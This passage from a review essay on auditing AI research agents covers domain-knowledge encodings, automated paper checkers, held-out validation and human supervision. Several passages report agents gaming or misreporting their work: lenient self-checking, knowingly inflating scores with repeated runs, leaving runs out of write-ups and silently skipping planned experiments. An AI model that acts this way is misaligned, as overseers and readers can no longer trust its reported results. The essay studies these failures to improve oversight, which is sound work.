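An audit can be hard to carry out even when the complete log is released. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note that a log of an agent's actions shows which papers it retrieved and which code it ran, but not which evidence supports a particular sentence. They propose measuring how many claims are linked to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the agent reports conflicting evidence, and how much work an audit takes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trace that was hard to audit because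 the evidence against a false claim was scattered across separate experiments. *EviGraph* (2026) describes an agent that stores its research as a graph of linked evidence so it can find and repair weak links as it works.

### The minimum record

Ding and colleagues provide a checklist for reviewers. They would not accept a link to a code repository unless it includes everything needed to rerun the result, or a few selected excerpts in place of a full trace. Their checklist and the errors described above suggest that a reader should ask for at least the following:

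- the exact version of the code, with its data and software environment;
- a labelled result file, and a link from every reported number to the run that produced it;
- a list of all runs, including abandoned ones, with their random seeds and the rule for choosing which to report;
- the full record of the model's version, instructions, actions and outputs;
- the source of any older method used for comparison, how much the agent tuned it and what it changed;
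- the original plan, with a date that the agent could not alter.

Most of this requires very little work from an agent, since its harness can save the files automatically. The harness can also insert numbers into the paper from the result files, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would prevent most misattribution.

The bicycle agent could supply this entire record and still be wrong, because its paper would match its files despite the one-day slip in the weather data. To notice the slip, an auditor would have to check when each wind reading became available, and comparing the paper with its files doesn't include that check.

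## Experiments on giving agents domain knowledge

Developers can encode a domain prior more or less strictly. The table shows the bicycle study's rule, "use only weather data available the evening before", in five forms, from loosest to strictest.

| Form of the prior | The bicycle rule in this form | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | A sentence in the agent's instructions | The agent misunderstands or ignores it |
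| Skill | A file on forecasting that contains the rule and an example | The agent never opens the file |
| Curated records or memory | A list of the times at which readings come out | The list is wrong, or the agent doesn't consult it |
| Specialised tool | A function that returns only the readings available at a given time | The agent reads the raw weather file instead |
| Enforced constraint | A harness that removes later readings before the agent starts | The rule itself is wrong or incomplete |

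Text, skills and records can influence what a model does but can't guarantee it. If a tool's code is right, it performs its step correctly every time the agent calls it. An enforced constraint holds whatever the model does, so the agent can't work around a mistake in it. Adam's model of yeast had this drawback, because it could not represent the likely explanation of the glutaminase result.

Most experiments on domain knowledge measure how often agents get a task right. This success rate affects how credible a finding is, but it does not show whether an agent reports its failures.

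### What skills add

A skill often combines written instructions with software. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested the two separately on 12 kinds of investment management task to find out which part helps. The tasks include choosing a portfolio within a client's limits and estimating a portfolio's losses under market stress. Programs scored the answers against hidden solutions.

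Without a skill, eight models had an average score of 36.6 out of 100. Written documents alone raised the score by 5.6 points and tools alone by 19.5. Packages containing both raised it by 16.2 points, so the documents seem to have added nothing to the tools on average. They did help on tasks where the difficulty was knowing the procedure or the required format of the answer. (The conditions also differed in one other respect in what the agents could access, so the packages' lower score doesn't prove that the documents did harm.)

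The tools helped most with heavy calculations. Finding the best portfolio of 30 shares requires a table of 900 numbers that describe how the shares' prices move together. When a model copies such a table into an optimisation program, the last few digits change, which changes the answer. The tools avoided this by passing the numbers directly from the task to the program. On the simplest portfolio problem, the packages raised the average score from 24.7 to 71.9. They made no difference to extracting standard figures from company filings, which the models could already do fairly well.

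Bek and colleagues wrote these packages for their benchmark, so the packages probably fit the tasks better than an ordinary skill would. Even so, good performance on the separate tasks did not guarantee a good result overall. The researchers chained the tasks into a nine-stage process in which the agent worked from its own earlier outputs. Its portfolios were close to optimal, but none of the 33 met the client's requirements. The control at every stage reported success, so a client who read only those reports would have believed the portfolios complied.

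Skills that agents write for themselves have performed much worse. In the same experiment, they raised the average score by 0.5 points, which is consistent with no effect. In a test described in *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote a skill for a task in one session, then attempted the task with it in a fresh session. Across three combinations of model and harness, these skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

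*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested generated skills that each serve a whole family of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, on cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and reporting, and nobody edited them. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks. They passed 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill, and 66.9% with an equally long set of instructions about office supplies. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the effect of leaving out the skill's examples or reference notes.

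The generated skills turned passes into failures about as often as they turned failures into passes. Some failures occurred because the skill's general advice, for example on filling in missing values, conflicted with the task's instructions. Huang's experiment did not include an expert-written skill, so it can't show whether any skill would have helped on these tasks. The models, from 2024 and 2025, also had to answer in a single step, without tools or feedback.

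One likely reason for these poor results is that a model that writes a skill from memory adds no information it didn't already have. *Learning by Doing* (2026) offers some support for this. It also produced skills automatically, but from records of verified runs. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, GPT-6 Luna at a low reasoning effort passed 72.8% of scenarios with these skills and 50.3% without them. On another benchmark, all three models did better with skills at the lowest effort than without skills at the highest. An automatic process can therefore produce useful skills if something outside the model has tested their content. This may be harder in research, where tasks repeat less often and few runs have results a program can verify.

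A good skill also helps only if the agent loads it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude scored 55.4% when instructed to load all the curated skills and 51.2% when it could choose which of them to load.

### Rules that a program enforces

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses several forms of domain knowledge to write laboratory protocols and the code to run them on automated instruments. The agent can look up background knowledge, and a language model reviews each draft protocol against criteria that experts helped to develop. A registry lists the physical limits of 22 instruments, and an ordinary program checks every command against it. Another ordinary program, the controller, lets the agent write code only after the draft passes review, and lets the code run only after every command passes the check.

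In one example, the agent set a centrifuge to 25,000 g (25,000 times the force of gravity), although the rotor's limit was 15,000 g. The command failed the check, and the controller sent the agent back to correct it. In another example, the agent sealed a plate before adding liquid to it.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and scored, from 0 to 1, how well its code stayed within the instruments' limits. They tested both new code and code with faults they had planted for the agent to repair.

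| Version of BioProAgent | Compliance of new code | Compliance after repairing faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.956 | 0.925 |
| Without knowledge lookup | 0.889 | not tested |
| Without the review and the check | 0.902 | 0.782 |
| Without the controller | 0.049 | 0.782 |

The second column is better evidence for enforced rules. The faulty code scored 0.782 before the agent worked on it, so without either the checks or the controller, the agent repaired nothing. The complete system repaired 90% of the faulty programs.

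The drop to 0.049 in the first column probably overstates what a controller would add to another agent. The same language model scored 0.996 when Liu and colleagues prompted it for the code without an agent, so removing the controller must have broken a system designed around it. The program that checks BioProAgent's commands also calculates the compliance score, which gives the complete system an advantage.

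The simple prompt scored so well because the model wrote cautious, simple code, but its accuracy in setting the instruments' parameters was only 0.287, compared with 0.610 for BioProAgent. A protocol can also stay within the limits without doing what the scientist wanted. For example, BioProAgent corrected the centrifuge command by lowering the force to 15,000 g, which is safe for the rotor, but an experiment that needs 25,000 g would then fail.

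An ordinary agent with access to the same checking program scored 0.210 on new code. Liu and colleagues say it often failed to use the program, but this can't be the whole explanation, because BioProAgent scored 0.902 even without its checks. Forcing the ordinary agent to continue until its code passed didn't help either, because it got stuck in a loop on every faulty program. The researchers think the long instrument files overwhelmed the ordinary agent, whereas BioProAgent replaces these files with short labels.

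The BioProAgent paper concludes that domain knowledge alone is insufficient, because Biomni, a specialised biomedical agent, scored 0.342 for the scientific quality of its protocols, while BioProAgent scored 0.591. But Biomni is a different system, so the gap could have many causes. The paper's ablation, which removed parts of BioProAgent, is a fairer test. Scientific quality fell only to 0.561 without the knowledge lookup, but to 0.403 without a tool for clarifying what the experiment should cover and to 0.262 without the controller. An LLM judge gave these scores, and all the experiments were simulations.

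### Naming a rule and explaining it

A written rule may help much less without an explanation of what it requires. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models write constitutive models, which predict how a material such as rubber or brain tissue responds to a load. A physically possible model has to satisfy nine constraints. For example, undeformed material must store no energy, and stretching it and letting it return to its original shape must not create any.

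A language model called the Creator wrote the code. A second one, the Inspector, judged whether the code met each constraint and sent it back if it did not. The study then used separate numerical tests to decide whether the code met the constraints. One test put the material through a closed loop of deformations and checked whether the total work was zero. Failing a test proves that the code violates a constraint, but passing means only that the test found no violation at the deformations used.

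In the main experiment, the prompts explained the constraints. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone as the Creator, 90% of its models passed all the tests, and adding an Inspector raised this to 95%. For Kimi K2.5, the share rose from 47% to 60%. Each percentage is based on 120 models, so the improvement for Opus could be due to chance.

Tacke and colleagues then repeated the experiment on one of their four datasets, a synthetic rubber, with prompts that named the nine constraints but did not explain them. They also tried a version in which the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself. The table shows how many models passed on this dataset.

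| Setup | Opus, explained | Opus, only named | Kimi, explained | Kimi, only named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 83% | 47% | 0% |
| With Inspector | 100% | 0% | 57% | 30% |
| With Inspector and numerical tests | 97% | 90% | 87% | 77% |

Without the explanations, the Opus Inspector objected to models that already met the constraints. In almost every round, the Creator responded by adding a term that depends on the change in the material's volume. This broke a different constraint, which requires the stored energy to stay the same if the material is rotated or reflected before loading. The problem is probably reflection, which reverses the sign of the quantity that measures volume. All 30 final models had this fault, and the Inspector approved them all.

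Tacke and colleagues consider this collapse specific to Opus with these prompts, because Kimi's Inspector still did more good than harm. But every setup did worse without the explanations. The numerical tests limited the loss to 7 points for Opus and 10 for Kimi, partly because the Inspector used the same tests that decided the final score.

### Names and procedures in equation discovery

Agents can also pick up domain knowledge from details such as the names of variables. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026), an agent sets the values of several variables, observes the result and tries to work out the equation that connects them. GPT-4o found 15 of 26 equations from science when the variables had abstract names such as A, B and C, and 22 when they had meaningful abbreviations such as v, m and t.

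Six of the seven models, all now old, did better with the abbreviations. For three of those six, the paper's text and table give different sizes for the gain, but both show an improvement.

The abbreviations probably helped because the equations were well known and the models could partly recall them. Recall would not work for a law that nobody has discovered, and familiar names can also mislead. One of the equations is F = m·g·h, which Knežević and colleagues call gravitational force, but m·g·h is gravitational potential energy, and the force is m·g. An agent that trusted the name more than its measurements would get this equation wrong.

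The researchers also tested knowledge of experimental method by guiding the agents to change one variable at a time and describe the effect, as students are taught to do. On 174 equations with abstract names, the model Qwen-32B solved 6.3% unaided, 8.6% when a program told it whether its hypotheses were correct, and 20.1% with both this feedback and the procedure. GPT-4o solved 16.1% unaided and 19.5% with the feedback, and adding the procedure did not help further.

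A procedure that helps agents on one kind of problem can hinder them on another. On equations that also contained numerical coefficients, the agents did slightly better without the procedure. Knežević and colleagues suspect that the procedure made the agents propose a hypothesis too early.

### Rediscovery and novelty in alloy design

A high-entropy alloy contains at least four metals in substantial amounts, and its properties depend on how its atoms are arranged. In *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design*, Peivaste and Belouettar (2026) asked an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash to find alloys that would form a particular crystal structure. The agent proposed a composition, and a classifier trained on experimental records estimated the probability that the alloy would have that structure. The agent then adjusted the composition and tried again.

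The domain prior was text in the agent's prompt. It gave the average amount of each metal in alloys with each structure, such as about 27% nickel for face-centred cubic (FCC), and typical values of other quantities that help predict the structure. The agent could depart from these starting points when the classifier's estimates gave it a reason to.

Peivaste and Belouettar scored the agent by its rediscovery rate, the share of its best proposals that closely resembled a real alloy the classifier had not seen in training. They also ran the agent without the prior, five times for each structure, and the rate was higher every time they compared the two setups. It was 42.7% without the prior against 38.0% with it for FCC, 68.6% against 12.0% for body-centred cubic (BCC), and 61.2% against 48.0% for a mixture of the two. Part of the BCC gap is due to chance, since the agent with the prior averaged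 18.0% over a full set of ten runs.

Without the written prior, the agent could rely only on the language model's training, and it kept proposing well-known alloys. Of its promising FCC proposals, 84.6% belonged to the family of the Cantor alloy, a much-studied mixture of cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel. For the mixed structure, only 39% of its proposals were distinct compositions, compared with 100% with the prior. Well-known alloys have many published variants, so a proposal near one is likely to match a real alloy in the test set.

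An agent can therefore score well on rediscovery by repeating the literature. A developer who adjusted the prompt to raise this score might end up with an agent that finds fewer new alloys.

Peivaste and Belouettar argue that the greater variety is more valuable for discovery. That is plausible, but variety doesn't show that the new alloys would work. Nobody has made any of them, and the classifier is unreliable for unfamiliar compositions. A random search easily found FCC and BCC candidates that the classifier rated at about 99% or higher, yet none was close to a real alloy.

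A random search and a standard optimisation method rediscovered almost nothing, which the researchers take as evidence that the written prior also kept the agent's proposals realistic. But the agent did at least as well on this measure without the prior, so the language model's own knowledge is enough to explain the agent's advantage over those two methods.

Rediscovery is still a useful first test, because an agent that can't find known alloys is unlikely to find good new ones. But rediscovery can't settle whether a new alloy has the predicted structure. To find that out, someone has to make the alloy and measure it.

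### When a strong prior hides the evidence

An agent that trusts established knowledge over a surprising result may be reasoning correctly. Suppose earlier research makes it 99 times as likely that wind reduces bicycle hires as that it has no effect. The agent's new data point the other way, and are ten times as likely if wind has no effect. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence. The first line below is for an agent that accepts the earlier research, and the second is for one that starts with even odds:

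99 × 1/10 = 9.9, or a 91% chance that wind reduces hires

1 × 1/10 = 0.1, or a 9% chance that wind reduces hires

The two agents draw opposite conclusions from the same data, and neither has made a mistake. The strong prior is legitimate because it comes from other evidence and because enough new data can overturn it. After two more independent studies with results that were just as contrary, the first agent's estimate would also be about 9%.

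When an agent reports only its conclusion, readers can't separate the new evidence from the agent's prior. A reader who sees "wind very probably reduces hires" can't tell that the new data were evidence against this. If the reader already accepts the earlier research, which gives odds of 99 to 1, and treats the agent's odds of 9.9 to 1 as new support, they will multiply the two and get odds of about 980 to 1. The correct odds are still 9.9 to 1. The agent can prevent this mistake by reporting its prior and the evidence from the new data separately.

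An enforced constraint works like a prior of exactly 0% or 100%, because data can't change it. Such a constraint is reasonable for the time at which a weather station publishes its readings or for the maximum speed of a rotor, but it would be a mistake for a claim that the study is supposed to test.

Using Bayes' rule also requires the agent to assess the data fairly. The two agents in Fa and Culjak's health-survey experiment did not, because each looked for the answer it was told to find. Prior knowledge can't justify this, because the preferred answer had already influenced how they measured the evidence.

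An agent may also stick to its first idea. In a sample of the equation-discovery runs, Knežević and colleagues found that Qwen-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of runs in one setting. Models also often kept a failed equation and adjusted a number in it. The researchers see this as possible confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief, but the models could equally have run out of ideas.

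### Choosing an encoding

The evidence for giving agents domain knowledge is strongest when a program can apply or test that knowledge. The finance tools and the numerical tests for material models both produced large gains, and the tests still worked when the written instructions were poor. When only text can convey a rule, the results favour text that explains what it requires and comes from experts or verified runs. The evidence for having an expert review a skill is more indirect, because none of these experiments compared the same skill before and after a review.

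Writing the prior down also lets other people question it. A metallurgist can read the alloy agent's prompt and object to the figure for nickel. The researchers discovered the model's own preference for the Cantor family only when they removed the prompt and examined what the agent proposed.

For the bicycle study, the developer could state the weather rule in the prompt, explain the reason for it and add a program that checks for violations. The program would replace every reading published after Monday evening with a random number and rerun Tuesday's forecast. If the forecast changed, it must have used information that would not have been available on Monday evening.

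## Experiments on automated checkers

A program that scrambles late weather readings can catch only the one mistake its developer had in mind, whereas a general checker has to find mistakes that nobody has described in advance. To test this, researchers plant errors in papers and run the checker on them. Its recall is the share of planted errors it reports, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose someone plants 50 errors in otherwise faultless papers, and a checker raises 80 alarms, 40 of which each identify a different planted error. Its recall is 80% (40 of 50) and its precision is 50% (40 of 80).

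Real papers have faults of their own, so an alarm that matches no planted error may still be correct. A list of the planted errors is enough to measure recall, but measuring precision requires someone to judge whether the alarms are correct.

### How researchers plant errors

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 74 preprints from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program found places where an error could go, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. A language model rewrote some of these passages, for example by reversing cause and effect, and explained why the new version was wrong. Another program discarded edits that broke the file's formatting, and a second model discarded those that looked like typos or were not really errors. People then audited 40 of the remaining edits and judged 33 to be valid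 errors, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect checker might score below 100%.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) also varied how serious the errors were. The study used four copies of each of 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One copy had no errors added, to test for false alarms. The other three each received up to four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind. A subtle numerical error might be a number in the abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

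### The CRED benchmark

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott designed their benchmark for papers like the 1,000 economics papers they had generated. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. A typical paper might report using census data and a particular regression method, and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either right or wrong, so a verifier can in principle check all of them.

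They first wrote a classification of the critical errors such a paper could contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It is at version 0.92, and they expect to revise it as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The benchmark measures how well a verifier detects the kinds of error CRED lists, so it doesn't show how well the verifier detects other kinds.

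Recall rose quickly. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex harness, reached 99%. The price of the cheapest verifier with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the price of the cheapest with 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups of models, most of them open-weight, were especially good value.

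The 99% figure is for papers with one error each. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, and bad papers usually have more than one. Even if recall did not fall, a verifier that misses one error in six would catch every error in a paper with five only 40% of the time, compared with 95% for a verifier with 99% recall.

Sol also has no matching precision figure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied precision with an older model, GPT-5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, and an expert judged its findings. A checker can raise its recall by reporting every possible error, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms the checker raised.

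The verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 papers and no paper free of errors, according to an article in The Economist that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. These counts are very sensitive to false alarms, because one wrong flag is enough to count a paper as having an error. If a checker examined 20 points in each paper and had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each point, it would report an error in about a third of perfect papers.

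The Economist also had the checking company Refine examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted. About one in ten had a serious error. That is far fewer than 842 in 1,000, but Refine used different models and a human reviewed the serious errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors are usually wrong statements, but a paper can also mislead by leaving something out. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. Eleven systems then caught between 30 and 71 errors each. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion.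 A careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures.

Agents' papers have this kind of fault too, such as the repeated training runs that Sol left out of its InnovationEval write-up.

A checker's recall also depends on the mix of errors, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A checker that catches 95% of arithmetic slips and 20% of design flaws would have a recall of 57.5% on an even mix of the two, but only 27.5% on real papers if nine in ten of their errors were design flaws. Nguyen and colleagues add that they used language models to plant the errors, and that these models may tend to create mistakes that other language models detect easily.

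Researchers can avoid these problems by using real errors that authors made. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a set of 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used papers that their authors had withdrawn. Models have improved greatly since both studies, so the figures mainly show that real errors can be hard to find.

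A more recent test used newer models but only a few papers. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) chose theory papers with errors he had helped correct, and asked models such as Claude Opus 4.8 to check the key result. According to The Economist, he concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. Toda told the models which result to check and challenged their answers when needed, so a user who didn't know about the error might have got less out of them.

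### Models, instructions and tools

Zubeldia and colleagues compared 12 reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical. Some models got a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Code is the same Claude model with software that lets it run programs and download papers.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning |
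|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code | Long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

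With the short request, the three models differed by about 50 points. The long instructions helped the weaker models most. Two small models, one trained on tens of thousands of conference reviews, caught less than 3% of the errors even in machine learning.

Tools helped where a program could do the checking. On the astrophysics papers with the long instructions, Claude Code caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical errors than Claude alone. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 27% for any other system. Reading them gave it no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the literature well enough to notice many false citations.

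False alarms were fairly rare outside mathematics. On the clean astrophysics papers, every system except the two small models had fewer than 9% of its alarms judged clearly false. For machine learning, the share was between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three models with long instructions. Of the alarms about mathematics, 30% were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates could be too low, because they exclude ambiguous alarms and because language models and programs judged the alarms with no human check. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical alarms, which may have favoured Skepthical.

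Users of automated checkers complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues studied a public website that runs the reviewer OpenAIReview. Its users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so their votes don't establish the tool's overall precision.

Peer reviewers also judge whether a paper is worth publishing. Nguyen and colleagues paired highly cited, prize-winning or highly rated conference papers with rejected or poorly rated ones. OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. This test is easier than real reviewing because it leaves out papers of middling quality. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of the comments about novelty and other qualities of the paper as a whole.

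### A different checker or a better one

When a developer chooses a second model to check the first one's work, the checker's ability seems to matter more than how different it is from the first model. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with OpenAIReview, recall ranged from 33.0% to 71.6% depending on the model. Combining all six models raised recall to 83.3%, 11.7 points above the best single model.

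Zubeldia and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.5 alone, given a shortened version of the long instructions, did about as well as Skepthical, which combines models from three companies. Skepthical scored 1.7 points higher in astrophysics and 0.6 higher in machine learning, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Using several different models can catch errors that the best one misses. Litvak's best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Rerunning the same model three times caught no additional errors, which suggests that the gain came from the differences between models and not just from extra attempts. Litvak didn't vary the randomness of the models' output, though, so reruns might catch more at other settings. In Song's earlier experiment, a mixed pair of models had no significant advantage over two reviews by the strongest model, so the value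 of using different models probably depends on the models and the task.

The eleven systems tended to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors were missed by all eleven. If the misses had been independent and the errors equally hard to catch, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. The combined total counts an error as caught if any one system reported it. To find those reports, someone would have to sort through the systems' comments, which numbered 3,641 on ten papers, although many are presumably duplicates.

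In all three studies, the checkers reviewed papers written by people, so the results don't show whether a model is more likely to miss errors in its own work.

A checker can also become less informative when authors start using similar ones. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports an AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. The search found major errors in 6.0% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. If that explains the drop, the newer papers may be better, but a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that such models miss.

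### When to trust a checker's confidence

A checker would save the most work if people had to review only its uncertain verdicts. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that their verifiers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to be used for deciding when a person could skip the review. Even a verifier with excellent recall can therefore have confidence scores that are little help in choosing which verdicts to review.

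One solution is to measure the error rate at each level of stated confidence rather than assume the stated confidence is accurate. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) does this for judges that decide whether an agent completed a task. The method uses cases with known answers to certify what share of verdicts the judge can make alone while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit, and people handle the rest.

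The calculation can go wrong because the cases are not independent. If 50 agents attempt the same 20 tasks, they produce 1,000 records, but a judge that is wrong about one task may get all 50 of that task's records wrong. A certificate that ignored this could let the judge decide 98% of cases, but when Ni redrew the tasks, the real error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples. Ni's certificate treats each task as a unit. With a 10% error limit, it let a small judge trained for the purpose decide 30% to 59% of cases on tool-use and web tasks. No other judge, including the frontier models, qualified for a certificate on both main datasets.

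People can label the outcomes of the tasks in Ni's experiment. A similar certificate for research papers would need a large set of papers whose errors are known, and it might not hold for a new field or a new model.

### Certifying a gain on held-out data

When a result is a score, a checker doesn't have to read the paper. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, had agents improve programs that predict how drug-like molecules behave, for example how long they stay in the body. There were 36 prediction tasks in three collections, called TDC, MoleculeNet and Polaris. The agents could change how the program described a molecule, change the model's code, or add training data from outside, but a lock on the files allowed only one kind of change at a time. The procedure had four steps:

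1. The evaluator set aside test data and never let the agent see the answers. It divided the remaining data into a training set and a validation set.
2. The agent tried many changes, and saw only how they affected the validation score.
3. For each kind of change, the researchers chose the version with the highest average gain on the validation set and froze it.
4. They retrained that version from scratch and scored it on the test data once.

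The gain on each task is (s − b)/|b|, where s is the new score and b is the original program's score, with the sign reversed if lower scores are better. A gain of 0.04 means a 4% improvement.

Some of the gains disappeared on the test set. On TDC, the best change to the model's code improved the validation score by 0.041 but the test score by only 0.003. Ning and colleagues attribute this to selecting the best of many trials on a small validation set. On Polaris, adding outside data improved the validation score by 0.022 but worsened the test score by 0.019, probably because the new measurements differed from those in the test. Judged by validation scores alone, both changes would have looked like improvements.

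Other gains held up on the test data. When the researchers chose the kind of change that had worked best on validation for each task, the average test gains were 0.013 on TDC, 0.011 on MoleculeNet and 0.042 on Polaris. Polaris has only four tasks, so its average is the least certain. A standard automated machine-learning program with the same number of trials gained only 0.006 on Polaris, so the agent contributed something that ordinary tuning did not. Outside data produced the largest individual gains, 0.17 for predicting whether the enzyme CYP2C9 acts on a drug and 0.08 for predicting a drug's half-life.

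Outside data can also contain the test answers. Ning and colleagues' harness compared new files with the test molecules and rejected some files that came from the same sources as the test set and contained 64% to 89% of its molecules. Without this filter, the agent could have trained on the answers and still passed the final test.

The same procedure would remove the lucky part of ScientistTwo's gains, provided that the system never saw the test scores.

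### Why agents still miss their own errors

GPT-5.6 Sol caught 99% of the errors in CRED, but nine of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate, and it checked its own work leniently in half of its inspected runs. The model can evidently recognise errors, so differences between the two situations must partly explain the contrast.

One difference is that a verifier's whole job is to find errors, whereas a research agent decides for itself what to check and when it has checked enough. Zubeldia and colleagues' tests of Claude Code show how much this can matter. When they requested a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any programs to check it. With the long instructions, the same model with the same tools wrote 21 such programs, and its recall rose by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Even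 then, it skipped the one check that required downloading other papers.

Incentives probably matter too. A verifier loses nothing by finding a fault, but a research agent that finds one has to do more work and may have no positive result to report. InnovationEval's agents recognised that their repeated runs would inflate the scores but continued. None of these experiments varied the incentive while holding the model and paper fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

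A checker's access to files also determines what it can find. Zubeldia and colleagues planted all their errors in the papers themselves, although the checker sometimes needed a cited source to recognise them. A reader with only the text could not have caught the agent that reported 400 training epochs when its logs showed 320. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) gave a language model the code and data for 4,452 published economics articles, all written by people, and had it try to reproduce the calculations. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78%). That count includes discrepancies in appendices and doesn't show how many affected a conclusion.

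Checking against files works only if the files record which results each claim depends on. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun et al., 2026) describes a ledger that stores these links. When someone corrects an experiment, a program can use the ledger to find every statement that relied on it. The ledger marks a result as verified only for what code can inspect, such as whether a run finished, and keeps this separate from scientific validity. In simulations with complete links, the program found every statement that a correction had undermined. When 5% of the links were missing, 17% of those statements stayed in the paper, because the program can miss a claim that depends on several results if even one of its links is absent.

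## Experiments and interviews on human oversight

A program can check whether an experiment finished, but usually not whether it was worth running or whether the result supports the paper's claims. Developers tend to leave those judgments to a person. Which problems that person can catch depends on when they look and how much of the work they can see.

### Five positions for a supervisor

Suppose the bicycle operator assigns an analyst to supervise the agent. The analyst could get involved at five points.

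| Position | Errors the analyst can see | Errors that stay hidden | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | A question that others have already answered or that nobody needs answered | Everything the agent does afterwards | Little, and only once |
| Approving the plan | An unfair comparison with the old program, or wind readings from the wrong day if the plan mentions them | Coding mistakes and departures from the plan | Little, but it takes an expert |
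| Stepping in at checkpoints | A drift away from the question, or a surprising result that the agent has dismissed | Whatever the agent's summary leaves out | Repeated interruptions, with the agent waiting each time |
| Inspecting the files | Misattributed numbers, unreported runs, the one-day slip in the weather data | Anything the agent never saved | Hours |
| Reading only the final paper | Contradictions, and conclusions that don't follow from the reported numbers | Most differences between the paper and the work | An hour or two |

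Checking the plan early can save a lot of work. If the analyst asks when each wind reading becomes available, the agent can correct the mistake before it runs anything. Nobody has seen results yet, so neither the analyst nor the agent can choose an analysis because it gives the most attractive answer. But a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. In *Into the Unknown*, Fable 5 never started four of the experiments it had planned, and a supervisor who approved the plan and then left would not have found out.

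Inspecting files is much slower. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of about three researchers took 82 minutes on average to rerun a published study's code and match a few chosen numbers. That is nearly four hours of combined work per group, even though the organisers already knew the code would run with small adjustments. Outsiders often can't inspect the files at all, because most developers in the survey by Ding and colleagues did not release a full record of their runs.

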